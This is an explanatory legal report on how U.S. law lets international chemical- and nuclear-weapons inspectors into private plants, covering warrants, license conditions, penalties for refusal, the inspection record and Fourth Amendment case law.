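The inspectors arrive on Monday at 9 a.m. with their BIS escorts and an FBI agent, and show their credentials. The company must now let them in. Its staff give the safety and site briefing, which may last until noon. The inspection may then last up to 24 hours, so it ends by noon on Tuesday unless the company agrees to more time. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the escorts and the plant's staff by noon on Wednesday, a week and three hours after the first notice. Within 90 days, the company must report to BIS what the inspection cost it.

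A refusal is harder to handle at a Schedule 1 facility because inspectors give only 24 hours' notice. If the State Department and the company use their full ten hours, 14 remain before the inspectors land, some of them probably at night. The government would have to find a judge quickly or keep the inspectors waiting.

### When refusal becomes an offense

Section 6726 makes it unlawful to "willfully" refuse entry or inspection, or to disrupt, delay or impede an inspection "authorized by this chapter". This seems at first to contradict section 6725, which gave the Texas company the right to refuse.

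Refusing an inspection is an offense only once the inspection is "authorized". If a company withholds consent, Section 6725 requires the government to "first obtain" a warrant "authorizing the requested inspection". The manager could lawfully refuse the Texas inspection on Wednesday evening because it was still only a request. By Monday the judge had authorized it, and the same refusal would have been an offense.

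The authorization in section 6726 could also mean the State Department's authorization of an inspection, but a court would almost certainly prefer the reading that lets both sections work. The Commerce Department's 1999 draft described the State Department as authorizing each inspection, and in the current BIS table the department sends an "inspection authorization" with its notice. If section 6726 referred to that authorization, the manager would have broken the law on Wednesday, and the right to refuse for no reason would be useless because exercising it would be an offense.

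Consent can also authorize an inspection, so a company that agrees to a visit and then locks the inspectors out of a building they need to see could violate section 6726 even without a warrant. Section 6725 has no rule about withdrawing consent during an inspection, so a company that changes its mind should say so openly and ask for a warrant rather than stall.

Even when a company has the right to refuse entry, section 6745 forbids it to willfully withhold declarations or fail to keep the records that the rules require.

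If the Texas manager keeps the gate shut from Monday to Friday despite the warrant, the company could owe up to $240,595 in civil penalties. According to eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, the maximum as of August 2026 is $48,119 per violation, and each day counts separately. The maximum for a paperwork violation is $9,624. Anyone who knowingly violates the inspection or record-keeping provisions can also face a criminal fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

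Congress originally set the maximum penalty for refusing an inspection at $25,000 a day, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement* rules still gave that figure in April 2026. But the State Department, which issues the penalty orders, lists the higher, adjusted figure in its regulation.

A penalty case moves too slowly to get an inspector into a plant promptly. BIS investigates and may send the company a letter of intent to charge, which gives it a chance to settle. If they do not settle, BIS asks the Secretary of State to issue a formal notice with a proposed penalty. The State Department's rule gives the company 15 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge must find that a violation more likely than not occurred, and sets the amount by considering factors such as the company's record, degree of fault and ability to pay. The department can change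 the decision within 30 days, and the company then has another 30 days to go to a federal court of appeals.

An injunction might compel a company to admit inspectors. Under section 6762, a federal district court can restrain a violation of section 6726 and order a company to take any action that the Act or the convention requires. A manager who ignored such an order would also be in contempt of court. The government could not use an injunction to avoid asking for a warrant, because section 6725 requires it to seek the warrant first.

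These sanctions are milder than the NRC's. A large chemical company could easily pay a few days of fines, and the Act's penalty sections do not let the government shut the plant. BIS can ban a company from exporting only after a conviction for a chemical weapons offense, so turning away inspectors would not be enough to trigger a ban. The threat of prosecution probably matters more than the fines, since it falls on the manager personally.

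### Challenge inspections

If a company refuses a challenge inspection, section 6725 requires the government to get a criminal search warrant. The warrant must be "based upon probable cause" and supported by oath, and it must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The government must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has violated the Act. The judge has no duty to issue this warrant promptly.

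The warrant requirement dates from April 1997, when the U.S. Senate approved the treaty with conditions "binding upon the President". One condition required him to certify that, if a company refused access, the government would get a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection and an administrative warrant for a routine one. Congress wrote the same distinction into the Act in 1998.

The convention's deadlines leave some time for this. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the OPCW gives the United States at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex then allows the country up to 108 hours after the landing to provide access inside the site, for a total of 120 hours, the same as for the plant in Texas. The State Department may choose when to notify the company, which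 then has four hours to answer. If the department acts promptly, the Justice Department could have several days to prepare its case.

Evidence is the bigger problem. Another government may base its suspicion on intelligence that it will not show to an American judge, or on satellite pictures that look odd but do not point to a crime. A country can request a challenge inspection to resolve a question about possible non-compliance, whereas the judge needs grounds to believe that someone has broken American law. The Justice Department would also have the awkward job of persuading an American court that a foreign accusation had some substance. An administration that disliked the inspection could make a weak case and let the judge refuse the warrant.

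Part X requires a country to give the "greatest degree of access" but lets it take into account its constitutional obligations on searches, seizures and property rights. A country that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, and it may not use the clause to hide a violation. If a judge denied the warrant, the United States could say that its Constitution prevented full access and offer, for example, shipping records or interviews with staff who agreed to talk.

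That defense holds only to the extent that the Constitution requires a criminal warrant, because the clause refers to constitutional obligations, not statutory ones. If an administrative warrant would satisfy the Fourth Amendment for some challenge inspections, Congress chose a stricter rule than the Constitution requires, and the convention does not clearly excuse it.

### The President's veto

Section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States", even if the company welcomes inspectors, if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The section applies to both routine and challenge inspections. It does not require him to give reasons or to propose another way of answering the inspectors' question. Only the President can use it, so a company with secret military work would have to persuade him to act.

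The United States had reserved a similar right in its nuclear offer, and the IAEA accepted it. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such right. Part X allows a government to protect national security through managed access, limiting what inspectors see by shrouding sensitive equipment, for example, but a complete refusal goes beyond managed access. A president who used section 6727 to stop a challenge inspection would be acting lawfully under U.S. law but very probably breaking the convention.

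Arms control specialists have criticized both the veto and the Act's ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories. They worry most that other countries will copy the veto. The United States wanted challenge inspections partly so that inspectors could look into suspicious sites abroad, and American diplomats would have a hard time complaining if another country passed a law with the same exception. The critics can also point to Article XXII, which prohibits reservations to the convention's articles, because a domestic law that lets one party opt out of an inspection has much the same effect as a reservation.

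Defenders of the Act reply that without the exceptions, the United States might have stayed outside the convention, and inspectors would have had no access to its chemical plants. The treaty faced strong opposition in Washington, some of it directed at the inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* urged the country to keep a chemical stockpile as a deterrent and counted freedom from "intrusive inspections" among the benefits. The Senate was wary enough to assert, in the first condition of its approval, a right to attach reservations despite Article XXII.

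They can also argue that the veto is narrower than it looks. Section 6727 requires the President to use it "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", and he must make the decision himself. But the section names nobody who could hold him to that objective, and the managed access rules already protect most of what a government could reasonably want to hide. The political argument is better. It explains why Congress put the veto in the Act, but it gives other countries no reason to leave the same clause out of their own laws.

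## Why does the Additional Protocol use both licenses and warrants?

Licenses were enough to get the IAEA into American nuclear sites while it visited only licensed plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running an advanced secret weapons program. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), Iraq had done some of this work near declared sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors find such programs, and the United States signed its own version on June 12, 1998.

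### What the Protocol adds

Under the Protocol, the United States must tell the IAEA about much more than its stocks of nuclear material. The declaration covers, among other things:

- uranium mines and plants that concentrate ore
- factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, zirconium tubes and reactor control rods
- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material
- every building on the site of a plant that the IAEA has selected for safeguards

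The IAEA can then request complementary access, which lets inspectors visit these places to check the declaration. They may look around, take photographs, use radiation detectors and examine shipping records. If the US government authorizes it, they may also take environmental samples, such as smears from a surface. But Article 4 forbids the IAEA to verify the declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors will probably never visit most of the declared places.

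The United States again volunteered to admit inspectors. The committee acknowledged that the IAEA would find little in a country that may lawfully have nuclear weapons, but hoped that the American example would persuade other countries to sign. By March 2004, 81 countries had signed a protocol, and 39 had brought one into force.

### The national security exclusion

The American version contains the whole model text and adds two rights. Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, lets the United States refuse to apply the Protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance". Article 1.c lets the country use managed access to protect such activities instead of keeping the inspectors out.

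The government can use the exclusion both to leave a place out of the declaration and to deny access if the IAEA later asks to visit. Linton Brooks, who then headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the committee that the United States could do this "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the IAEA had no right to challenge the decision. He also assured the senators that it was not a "national inconvenience exemption". However, only American officials can enforce that limit, since the department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision. As under Part 75, a company cannot invoke the exclusion itself.

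### Two agencies

The act that carries out the Protocol became law on December 18, 2006. Its link to an unrelated subject, nuclear trade with India, helped it advance. The U.S. Senate's *To exempt from certain requirements of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2006), a July bill, combined the two, and the Protocol's provisions became the second title of the final act.

President George W. Bush divided responsibility for implementing the Additional Protocol among several agencies in February 2008. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes To Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the NRC is responsible for its own licensees and those of the Agreement States, except at sites where the Energy or Defense Department takes the lead. The Commerce Department is responsible for commercial activities that the NRC does not cover.

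Commerce had to be involved because many of the places in the declaration need no nuclear license, so the NRC has no license to which it can add a condition. For example, a factory can make zirconium tubes without handling uranium, and a laboratory can study parts of the enrichment process without using nuclear material.

Even within the uranium industry, firms answer to different agencies. Commerce's rules cover hard-rock mines and plants that concentrate ore by physical methods, while an ore processing plant with an NRC license reports to the NRC. A mine owner who may insist on a warrant can therefore send ore to a mill whose license requires it to admit inspectors.

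### How Commerce gets inspectors in

If the IAEA has a question about a declaration, it must normally let the United States answer before requesting a visit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary access*, BIS passes the question to the company, which usually has 15 days to respond, and a good answer may make the visit unnecessary.

If the IAEA still wants to visit, the government must give the company written notice, as it does for a chemical inspection. Section 8123 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code then requires an official to "seek or have" the consent of the owner or person in charge, who may again refuse "for any reason or no reason".

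The Code of Federal Regulations gives the company four hours to agree before BIS seeks an administrative warrant. The IAEA normally needs to give the United States only 24 hours' notice, so BIS has at most 20 hours left to get the warrant from a judge.

As in a chemical case, the judge normally hears only the government and must issue the warrant promptly if the affidavit meets the statute's requirements. It must state that:

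- the Protocol is in force and covers the location
- the purpose and the request comply with Article 4
- the inspectors will do and collect only what Article 6 allows
- the search will cover listed items, documents and areas, at stated times

The affidavit must also give one of two grounds for choosing the location. The first is specific evidence that gives probable cause to believe that required information is incorrect or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this. The second is that the government chose the location under "a reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria".

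"Probable cause" is also the standard for a criminal warrant, but here the evidence only has to point to a faulty report, so an honest mistake in a company's figures could be enough. The government can investigate a doubtful nuclear declaration with an administrative warrant because Congress did not copy the chemical statute's requirement of a criminal warrant for the more suspicious cases.

These grounds do not fit the Protocol exactly. The IAEA may visit mines "on a selective basis" to check that nobody is hiding nuclear activity. A neutral plan could justify such a visit, but the plan must not become the systematic checking that Article 4 forbids. Choosing a few mines at random would probably count as a neutral plan and comply with Article 4.

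A warrant for an equipment factory is harder to justify, because the IAEA may visit one only to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration. A minor discrepancy may fall short of probable cause, and the IAEA is hardly using neutral criteria when it picks a factory because of a discrepancy. The government could argue that visiting every factory with an unresolved discrepancy is a neutral plan. Otherwise, it would have to build its case from the company's answers to the earlier questions.

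The Protocol allows for some of these failures. If the United States cannot provide access to an equipment factory, Article 5.b requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. BIS might offer documents, or ask a neighboring business to admit the inspectors under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*. The Protocol has no such provision for a declared mine. A mine owner's refusal could therefore cause the government more trouble than a factory owner's, though both have the same right to refuse.

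Section 8124 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse, delay or impede complementary access "authorized by this subchapter". As with chemical inspections, this must mean access that already has consent or a warrant. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, before any adjustment for inflation. Each day of refusal counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a warrant for three days could owe $75,000. Like a chemical company, it would have 15 days to request a hearing. Commerce's enforcement rules also provide for criminal proceedings.

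### Access at two hours' notice

Inspectors checking fuel assemblies might also ask to see a locked workshop elsewhere on the site. When such a request accompanies a design check or an ad hoc or routine inspection there, Article 4.b lets the IAEA give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This leaves little time to move or hide anything, a sensible precaution after Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program from inspectors.

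Two hours is also less time than BIS gives a company to answer a request for consent. Section 8123 therefore lets the government enter without consent or a warrant in these cases, but only to the extent that doing so is "consistent with the Fourth Amendment".

Congress removed the consent requirement it had created, but it could not remove any requirement in the Constitution. It also did not try to settle which sites the government may enter without a warrant. If a court decided that officials needed a warrant to enter the workshop, the exception would not apply, and they would have to get one from a judge before the two hours ran out.

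The exception to the 24-hour notice rule mostly concerns companies that hold NRC licenses, since it applies only at sites where the IAEA is already checking a nuclear facility. A zirconium tube factory with no reactor or nuclear material on its site would still get 24 hours' notice.

### Can a licensee refuse?

NRC licensees are subject to two rules that seem to conflict. Section 75.8(d) of the NRC's regulations requires a licensee to allow "NRC-approved" complementary access. The 2008 rule also put this duty into the licensing regulations for reactors and nuclear materials. But Section 8123 lets the owner of a location withhold consent. The U.S. Code defines a location as any place that the United States declares or the IAEA specifies, with no exception for NRC licensees.

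The preamble to the 2008 rule does not resolve this conflict or mention an owner's consent or a warrant. It describes the rule as codifying treaty and statutory obligations that the commission has "no discretion or authority to modify", and gives this as the reason the NRC did not ask for public comment. A company could use that sentence against the NRC, because the company's right to refuse is also in a statute. A correction by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009), issued two months after the rule, dealt only with headings.

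Section 8121 can reconcile the rules because it forbids any complementary access that does not follow the 2006 act. The NRC could therefore approve a visit only if the government had consent or a warrant, or if the two-hour exception applied. The licensee's duty under section 75.8 would begin then. This is probably the better reading, because a regulation cannot take away a right that Congress granted. A licensee that defied a warrant would then have to answer to the NRC and also face the penalties in the 2006 act.

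The NRC could reply that it already has the company's consent. Section 8123 allows officials to "seek or have" consent, and a company might have given it by accepting a license that requires access. The 2006 act also seems to have no equivalent of the chemical statute's ban on making companies waive constitutional rights in return for federal benefits. But it is hard to say that existing licensees consented, because the NRC's rule applied to them from the day it was published and they had no chance to comment on it.

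The President's order provides some support for the NRC's position. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* chapter, it expressly authorizes only the Secretary of Commerce to obtain warrants, and only for locations under Commerce's rules. This may mean that officials expected NRC licensees to admit inspectors without a warrant. Still, the act lets "the United States Government" apply for a warrant, and the order gives other agencies general authority to do what the Protocol requires, so the Justice Department could probably seek a warrant if a licensee refused.

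The rules on punishment are clearer, despite a contradiction in the 2008 document. Its preamble says that willful violations "will be subject to criminal enforcement" under the Atomic Energy Act. But section 75.53(c), added by the same document, removes those criminal sanctions from every provision that implements the Protocol. The regulation prevails over the preamble, so a manager who willfully blocks a routine inspection can be prosecuted under the Atomic Energy Act, but one who blocks complementary access at the same plant can be prosecuted only under the 2006 act.

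The NRC can still use its civil powers, including issuing orders and acting against a license. Most licensees would probably hesitate to test their right to refuse, because they need the commission's approval for many other things.

### Where licensing ends

Suppose two companies make the same zirconium tubes. One also keeps uranium on site under an NRC license, while the other buys and shapes only metal. The IAEA finds an inconsistency in the declarations for both factories and asks to visit.

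The first company deals with the NRC, and refusing inspectors could put its license at risk even if the 2006 act gives it the right to refuse. The second deals with BIS. It has no nuclear license to lose, and it can keep the inspectors out until a judge issues a warrant. Although the tubes are identical, only the first company has duties under a nuclear license.

Congress could have treated the factories alike by requiring a license to make zirconium tubes. It would then have needed to license the other equipment makers and the research laboratories too. Their work often involves no nuclear material, and the licenses would have served mainly to let inspectors visit. A warrant procedure was much simpler, and Congress already had one in the chemical statute.

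## What has happened when inspectors came to American plants?

The IAEA first inspected American reactors in 1962, five years before President Johnson's offer. It visited three research reactors and a power reactor to test its procedures on plants of different designs. Since the safeguards agreement took effect in 1980, its inspectors have made more than 800 visits, mostly to sites that hold government material.

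The fullest count comes from White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a paper of about 2017 from a national laboratory and the nuclear industry's trade association. Between 1981 and 1990, the IAEA carried out 209 inspections at 14 facilities: six nuclear power stations, six fuel factories, a storage site and a centrifuge enrichment plant. That is an average of about 15 visits each over ten years. From 1994 on, inspectors made over 600 visits to five sites under the Energy Department's program. (The paper puts the total at "over 700" in one place and between 700 and 1,000 in another, but its figures for the two periods add up to more than 800.)

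The license model's longest trial on commercial plants was therefore in the 1980s. Neither White-Horton and Lane nor Hanks's NRC paper, *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* (2014), mentions a company that refused an inspector. But both are short conference papers, one about a database and the other about the burden on plants, and could easily have left out a dispute that the NRC settled with a few telephone calls.

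### From power stations to a plutonium vault

In 1994, the Energy Department began letting international inspectors into vaults of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the military no longer needed. The inspectors went to Hanford in Washington State, Rocky Flats in Colorado, Y-12 in Tennessee and a plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. As the government moved or diluted the material, the inspections at these sites ended. The plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford went to the K-Area vault at Savannah River, which became the fifth site inspected.

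The Lynchburg plant belonged to the Naval Nuclear Fuel Division of BWXT, a private company. Inspectors checked a project there to dilute 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. The government took the plant off the Eligible Facilities List after the work ended in June 2006. So a company can do sensitive military work and still admit inspectors to a separate part of its site if the government wants them there.

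The United States had offered close to 300 facilities for IAEA safeguards, but by December 2020, according to the NRC, the Savannah River vault was the only American facility under IAEA inspection. The IAEA's list for 2019 also had just one American site. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* reports that the list had three facilities each in China, France and Britain, including commercial plants. The position may have changed since 2020, but the NRC estimates that only 10 organizations a year do the paperwork under Part 75, which suggests that few private plants are involved.

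According to one NRC page, the IAEA has selected about 20 American facilities for inspection, 12 of them licensed by the NRC. Another NRC page lists 13 licensed facilities that were inspected at various times between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium.

The NRC does not explain the difference. The lower figure may leave out the dilution projects, since White-Horton and Lane list six power stations and six fuel factories for the 1980s, a total of 12. Or it may treat Lynchburg as an Energy Department site, as White-Horton and Lane do, though that would not explain why they count six fuel factories and the NRC counts five. By either figure, the IAEA has inspected about 5 percent of the more than 250 licensed facilities it could choose from.

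The NRC has submitted several hundred entries about its licensees since the Additional Protocol took effect in 2009. The United States was also the first nuclear-weapon state to host complementary access, the Protocol's term for inspectors' visits. Hiroshima for Global Peace does not identify the site, so its account does not show whether a private owner had to consent.

### Two visits to Urenco

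The IAEA selected one enrichment plant for reporting only, Urenco USA's centrifuge plant in Eunice, New Mexico, but IAEA staff still visited it in 2014 and 2015.

White-Horton and Lane call both Urenco visits inspections. Hanks, however, explains that a plant selected for reporting is not open to inspection in the treaty's sense. The Initial Protocol lets IAEA staff visit such a plant only to check its design description, at the start and after major changes. The Urenco visits were therefore probably design checks.

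A design check can take IAEA staff further into a building than a routine inspection, because they may need to go beyond the points agreed in the facility attachment. A company selected only for reporting should still plan how to show IAEA staff around its most sensitive areas, although they will visit much less often.

Full safeguards at Urenco would take much more work. Hanks describes centrifuge plants as among the most complicated and labor-intensive that the IAEA safeguards, and says inspections there would include a limited number of unannounced visits. In 2014 the agency was still debating how to handle a new plant of this kind in a nuclear-weapon state. The expense may help explain why the agency settled for reports.

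### What selection costs a plant

The work starts with the design questionnaire. The United States must give the IAEA the plant's details within 45 days of selection, and officials must review the answers first, so the company has less than 45 days to write them. The company needs people who understand each process well enough to say where uranium enters, leaves and accumulates. Mistakes are serious because the IAEA bases its whole inspection plan on the answers.

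A company whose plant is selected may have to change its accounting software. American plants already send figures to a national database, but a selected plant must add the IAEA's codes for each type of material and the basis for each measurement. An enrichment plant may also have to divide its accounts among several material balance areas where American rules needed only one. Reporting-only plants do almost the same paperwork as plants under full safeguards, so they mainly avoid the inspections.

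The burden of those inspections depends on the type of plant. Reactor fuel comes in separate assemblies, which inspectors can count and sample at random. A fuel factory or enrichment plant handles uranium in bulk, so its yearly stocktaking takes more people and measurements. Hanks expects at least five or six inspectors to be working in different parts of an enrichment plant at once, and admits that the NRC's duty to escort them at all times becomes "very difficult" during a stocktaking.

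Hanks gives no dollar figures. The government probably has the data for an estimate, because the site reports filed in the Oak Ridge database after each inspection include the hours worked by everyone involved.

To reduce the burden, Hanks suggests training companies that are new to safeguards, writing access procedures before inspectors arrive, and having the NRC and the IAEA share equipment. He also wants the IAEA to accept some of the NRC's inspection results. This might save a lot of labor, but the IAEA would then be relying on the government whose reports it is supposed to check.

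### A chemical inspection every month

When the OPCW began inspecting American industry in 2000, it had already inspected more than 300 industrial sites in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Some of those sites belonged to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so managers at a few head offices already knew what to expect.

The United States submitted its first industry declarations in March 2000 and completed its first inspection in May. By February 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had hosted 67 inspections and passed on about 7,400 declarations and amendments. It marked the hundredth inspection with a ceremony around late 2008. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) reported that inspections took place about once a month and that it had also made 84 visits to help sites prepare. At that rate the total would now be above 300, but the pace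 may well have changed.

The program is still running. In its current guidance, BIS tells some companies that have stopped making declarable chemicals in 2026 to file a form, because the OPCW could otherwise choose their plants for inspection in the first three months of 2027, before it receives the new declarations.

Much of the work for the company is in the records. At a Schedule 2 plant, the inspectors ask for a balance covering the previous three years and the current year to date. For a chemical the plant makes, the calculation is:

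opening stock + amount produced = amount transferred + closing stock

The two sides rarely match exactly, because some of the chemical becomes waste and some stays in the drums, and the company has to explain the gap. At a Schedule 3 plant, inspectors usually need only to spot-check documents such as production logs, maintenance records and utility reports.

BIS's guide to lessons from these inspections does not give their usual length or cost. Many visits could be shorter than the legal limits. The bureau should be able to calculate an average cost from the reports that companies must send it.

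The guide also does not mention any company that refused entry or any warrant that BIS requested. This is only weak evidence that neither ever happened, because BIS wrote the guide to help companies prepare for a visit and would have little reason to describe a court case in it.

### What a lack of refusals can prove

In 1991, before countries had finished negotiating the convention, the lawyer Carnahan wrote in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* that it was "inevitable" that some American owner would eventually refuse to admit inspectors. An owner might want to protect a trade secret, hide an unrelated crime, or oppose arms control. He estimated that routine inspections might cover thousands of sites and challenge inspections as many as 50,000.

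With only one inspection a month, that prediction has few chances to come true. Even if companies consented to all of the first 100 chemical inspections, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At 12 inspections a year, that would mean a refusal roughly every three years, often enough for BIS to need a reliable way of getting warrants.

Companies also have good reasons to cooperate that have little to do with penalties. During the negotiations, the chemical industry's main trade association supported a ban on chemical weapons. BIS helps plants prepare, and a company that refuses entry may gain only a few days before a judge signs the warrant. Many managers must find it easier to give the briefing and drive the inspectors around.

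The nuclear record also provides little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave. The Eligible Facilities List leaves out national security sites, so some of the owners with the strongest reasons to resist never receive a request. Most of the roughly 800 inspections took place under the Energy Department's program, where the government had volunteered its own material.

The records show that international inspectors can work repeatedly in American commercial plants without stopping production. They are much weaker evidence that either law would survive a court challenge from a company with a valuable secret and enough money for a long case.

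### Soviet inspectors at a Utah rocket plant

The United States has also brought foreign inspectors to a private plant without relying on either of these laws. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles and let each side keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987.

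According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Magna was the only American defense plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection. Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week.

The government's On-Site Inspection Agency worked with Hercules to build a double fence nine feet high and two miles long around the 185-acre site. It also trained the plant's employees and managers in security and the terms of the treaty. The first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on July 2, 1988. They watched the traffic leaving the plant and patrolled the fence. They could also inspect any vehicle that carried a missile stage or had declared cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, roughly the size of the Pershing II's first stage.

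American escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the agency, told reporters that the escorts would make sure the inspectors did "what they have to, but no more." He praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after a start that was difficult, according to the Federation of American Scientists account. In the first year, the American and Soviet team chiefs met weekly, which helped them settle minor problems.

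The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union. Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home* reported that the last Russian team had to leave by May 31, 2001, almost 13 years after the first one arrived.

Other defense contractors received Soviet inspectors. At its Convair plant in San Diego, General Dynamics gave each visitor toiletries and a San Diego Zoo T-shirt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*. The company served swordfish and sometimes borscht, but turned down a request for vodka.

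### What bound Hercules?

The published history of the Magna inspections does not identify a statute, license or contract clause that obliged Hercules to accept them. It describes planning between the government and its contractors, which suggests that the company agreed. Hercules had built missile motors for the government and presumably wanted more defense work, so refusing could have hurt its business even if no clause required consent.

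The terms were also fairly easy to accept. The inspectors worked mainly at the exit and along the fence, and the vehicle checks concerned large cargo. A company would have more to lose if inspectors could walk along its production line or read its files.

The government can also write the duty into a contract. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, relied on a Supreme Court case from 1946, *Zap v. United States*. Zap had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts in order to win its business. The Court held that he had given up any claim to privacy in the records of those contracts. (It later vacated the judgment on other grounds.)

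Stockton warned that it would be a "significant leap" to conclude that every contractor could be made to accept treaty inspectors. Under the lower-court cases he discusses, a condition must be rationally connected to the bargain. One court let the government require companies with offshore exploration permits to hand over the data they gathered. Another stopped a city from requiring a developer to give up his geothermal wells without payment as a condition of selling him land. By that test, a missile manufacturer could probably agree to missile inspections as a term of its contract, but the same term would be hard to defend in a contract for office furniture.

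Stockton recommended a standard clause in which federal contractors that handled chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention would consent to inspection. Congress rejected that approach in the 1998 act, but the act bans such clauses only for purposes related to the convention. The ban would not stop the government from putting an inspection clause in its contracts under a different treaty.

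## Can a license condition take the place of a warrant under the US Constitution?

A license can oblige a company to admit inspectors, but the Fourth Amendment determines whether they may enter without a judge's approval. For nuclear plants, a license condition can probably take the place of a warrant, mainly because the government already regulates nuclear material so heavily and less because the company agreed to the condition.

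A treaty doesn't override the Fourth Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of American civilians overseas, four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from constitutional limits. A company can therefore make the same objections to a treaty inspection as to an inspection by the city fire department.

### The right to demand a warrant

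Businesses have had a clear right to turn away fire inspectors who lack a warrant since 1967, when the Supreme Court decided two cases on the same day. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but it made one easy to get. Inspectors don't need to suspect anything about a particular apartment if they choose it by reasonable standards, such as the age of the building or the time since the last inspection. The administrative warrants in the chemical weapons act come from this idea.

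*See v. City of Seattle* extended the warrant requirement to businesses. The Court threw out the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. But it left open how the requirement applies to "licensing programs" that require inspection, and said it would decide those disputes case by case.

### A locked liquor storeroom

The U.S. Supreme Court considered part of this question in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). A federal tax agent at a party on a New York caterer's premises noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws. Agents returned during another party, inspected the cellar without the manager's consent and asked him to open the liquor storeroom. When the company's president arrived and asked whether they had a warrant, they said they didn't need one. He still refused to unlock the room, so an agent broke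 the lock, and they took bottles they apparently suspected the caterer of refilling.

The government argued that liquor had always been a special case. England had let officials into brewing houses on demand since 1660. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress gave inspectors broad powers to enter distilleries. The Court agreed that Congress could design whatever liquor inspections it thought necessary. However, it ruled for the caterer because Congress had made it an offense to refuse an inspector, with a $500 penalty, and had not authorized agents to break in without a warrant.

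So a government may have the power to punish a refusal without having the power to enter by force. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented, thought Congress could hardly be so naive as to let a dealer choose between paying a $500 fine, the price of four or five cases of spirits in 1970, and having a large illegal stock discovered. He had a point about the amount, but Congress could have raised it.

Like the liquor laws, Part 75 punishes refusal but does not authorize forced entry. If a fuel plant refuses to admit the NRC escort and the IAEA inspector, they will need a court order to enter, even if the company clearly has a duty to let them in.

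In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent asked a pawnshop operator who was licensed to sell guns to open his storeroom. When the dealer asked about a warrant, the agent showed him the statute. The dealer let him in without any use of force, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles. Although federal gun regulation was much younger than liquor regulation, the Court upheld the inspection because a dealer who "chooses to engage in this pervasively regulated business and to accept a federal license" knows that inspectors will come. This reasoning combines an argument about the trade with one about the license, and lawyers have often treated the two as one since.

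### Plumbers and quarries

The government then tried to extend the exception to nearly every workplace. An Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor refused to let a federal safety inspector into the working areas of his shop. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that he could get one without evidence that the shop was unsafe if he showed that it met reasonable standards for choosing places to inspect.

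The safety law covered almost every business with employees and gave inspectors no guidance on whom to visit or when. The Court tried to limit its ruling to that law, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) warned of "substantial repercussions" for environmental enforcement, which also relied on inspections.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections of mines. An inspector had come to a Wisconsin quarry to check whether its owner had fixed 25 safety violations. After about an hour, the company's president stopped him and demanded a warrant. The Court thought a warrant would add little, because the mining law already required at least two inspections a year for surface mines and four for underground mines, and set out the standards operators had to meet.

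The quarry company replied that the federal government had regulated quarries only since 1966. The Court did not think warrantless inspections required a long history of regulation. If they did, the justices wrote, "new or emerging industries" such as nuclear power could never face them, however carefully Congress designed the inspections.

The mining law in *Dewey* allowed inspections without a warrant but, like the liquor law in the storeroom case, did not let inspectors force their way in. If an operator refused entry, the Labor Department had to ask a federal court for an injunction. In court, the operator could object to a particular search or ask the judge to protect something unusually private.

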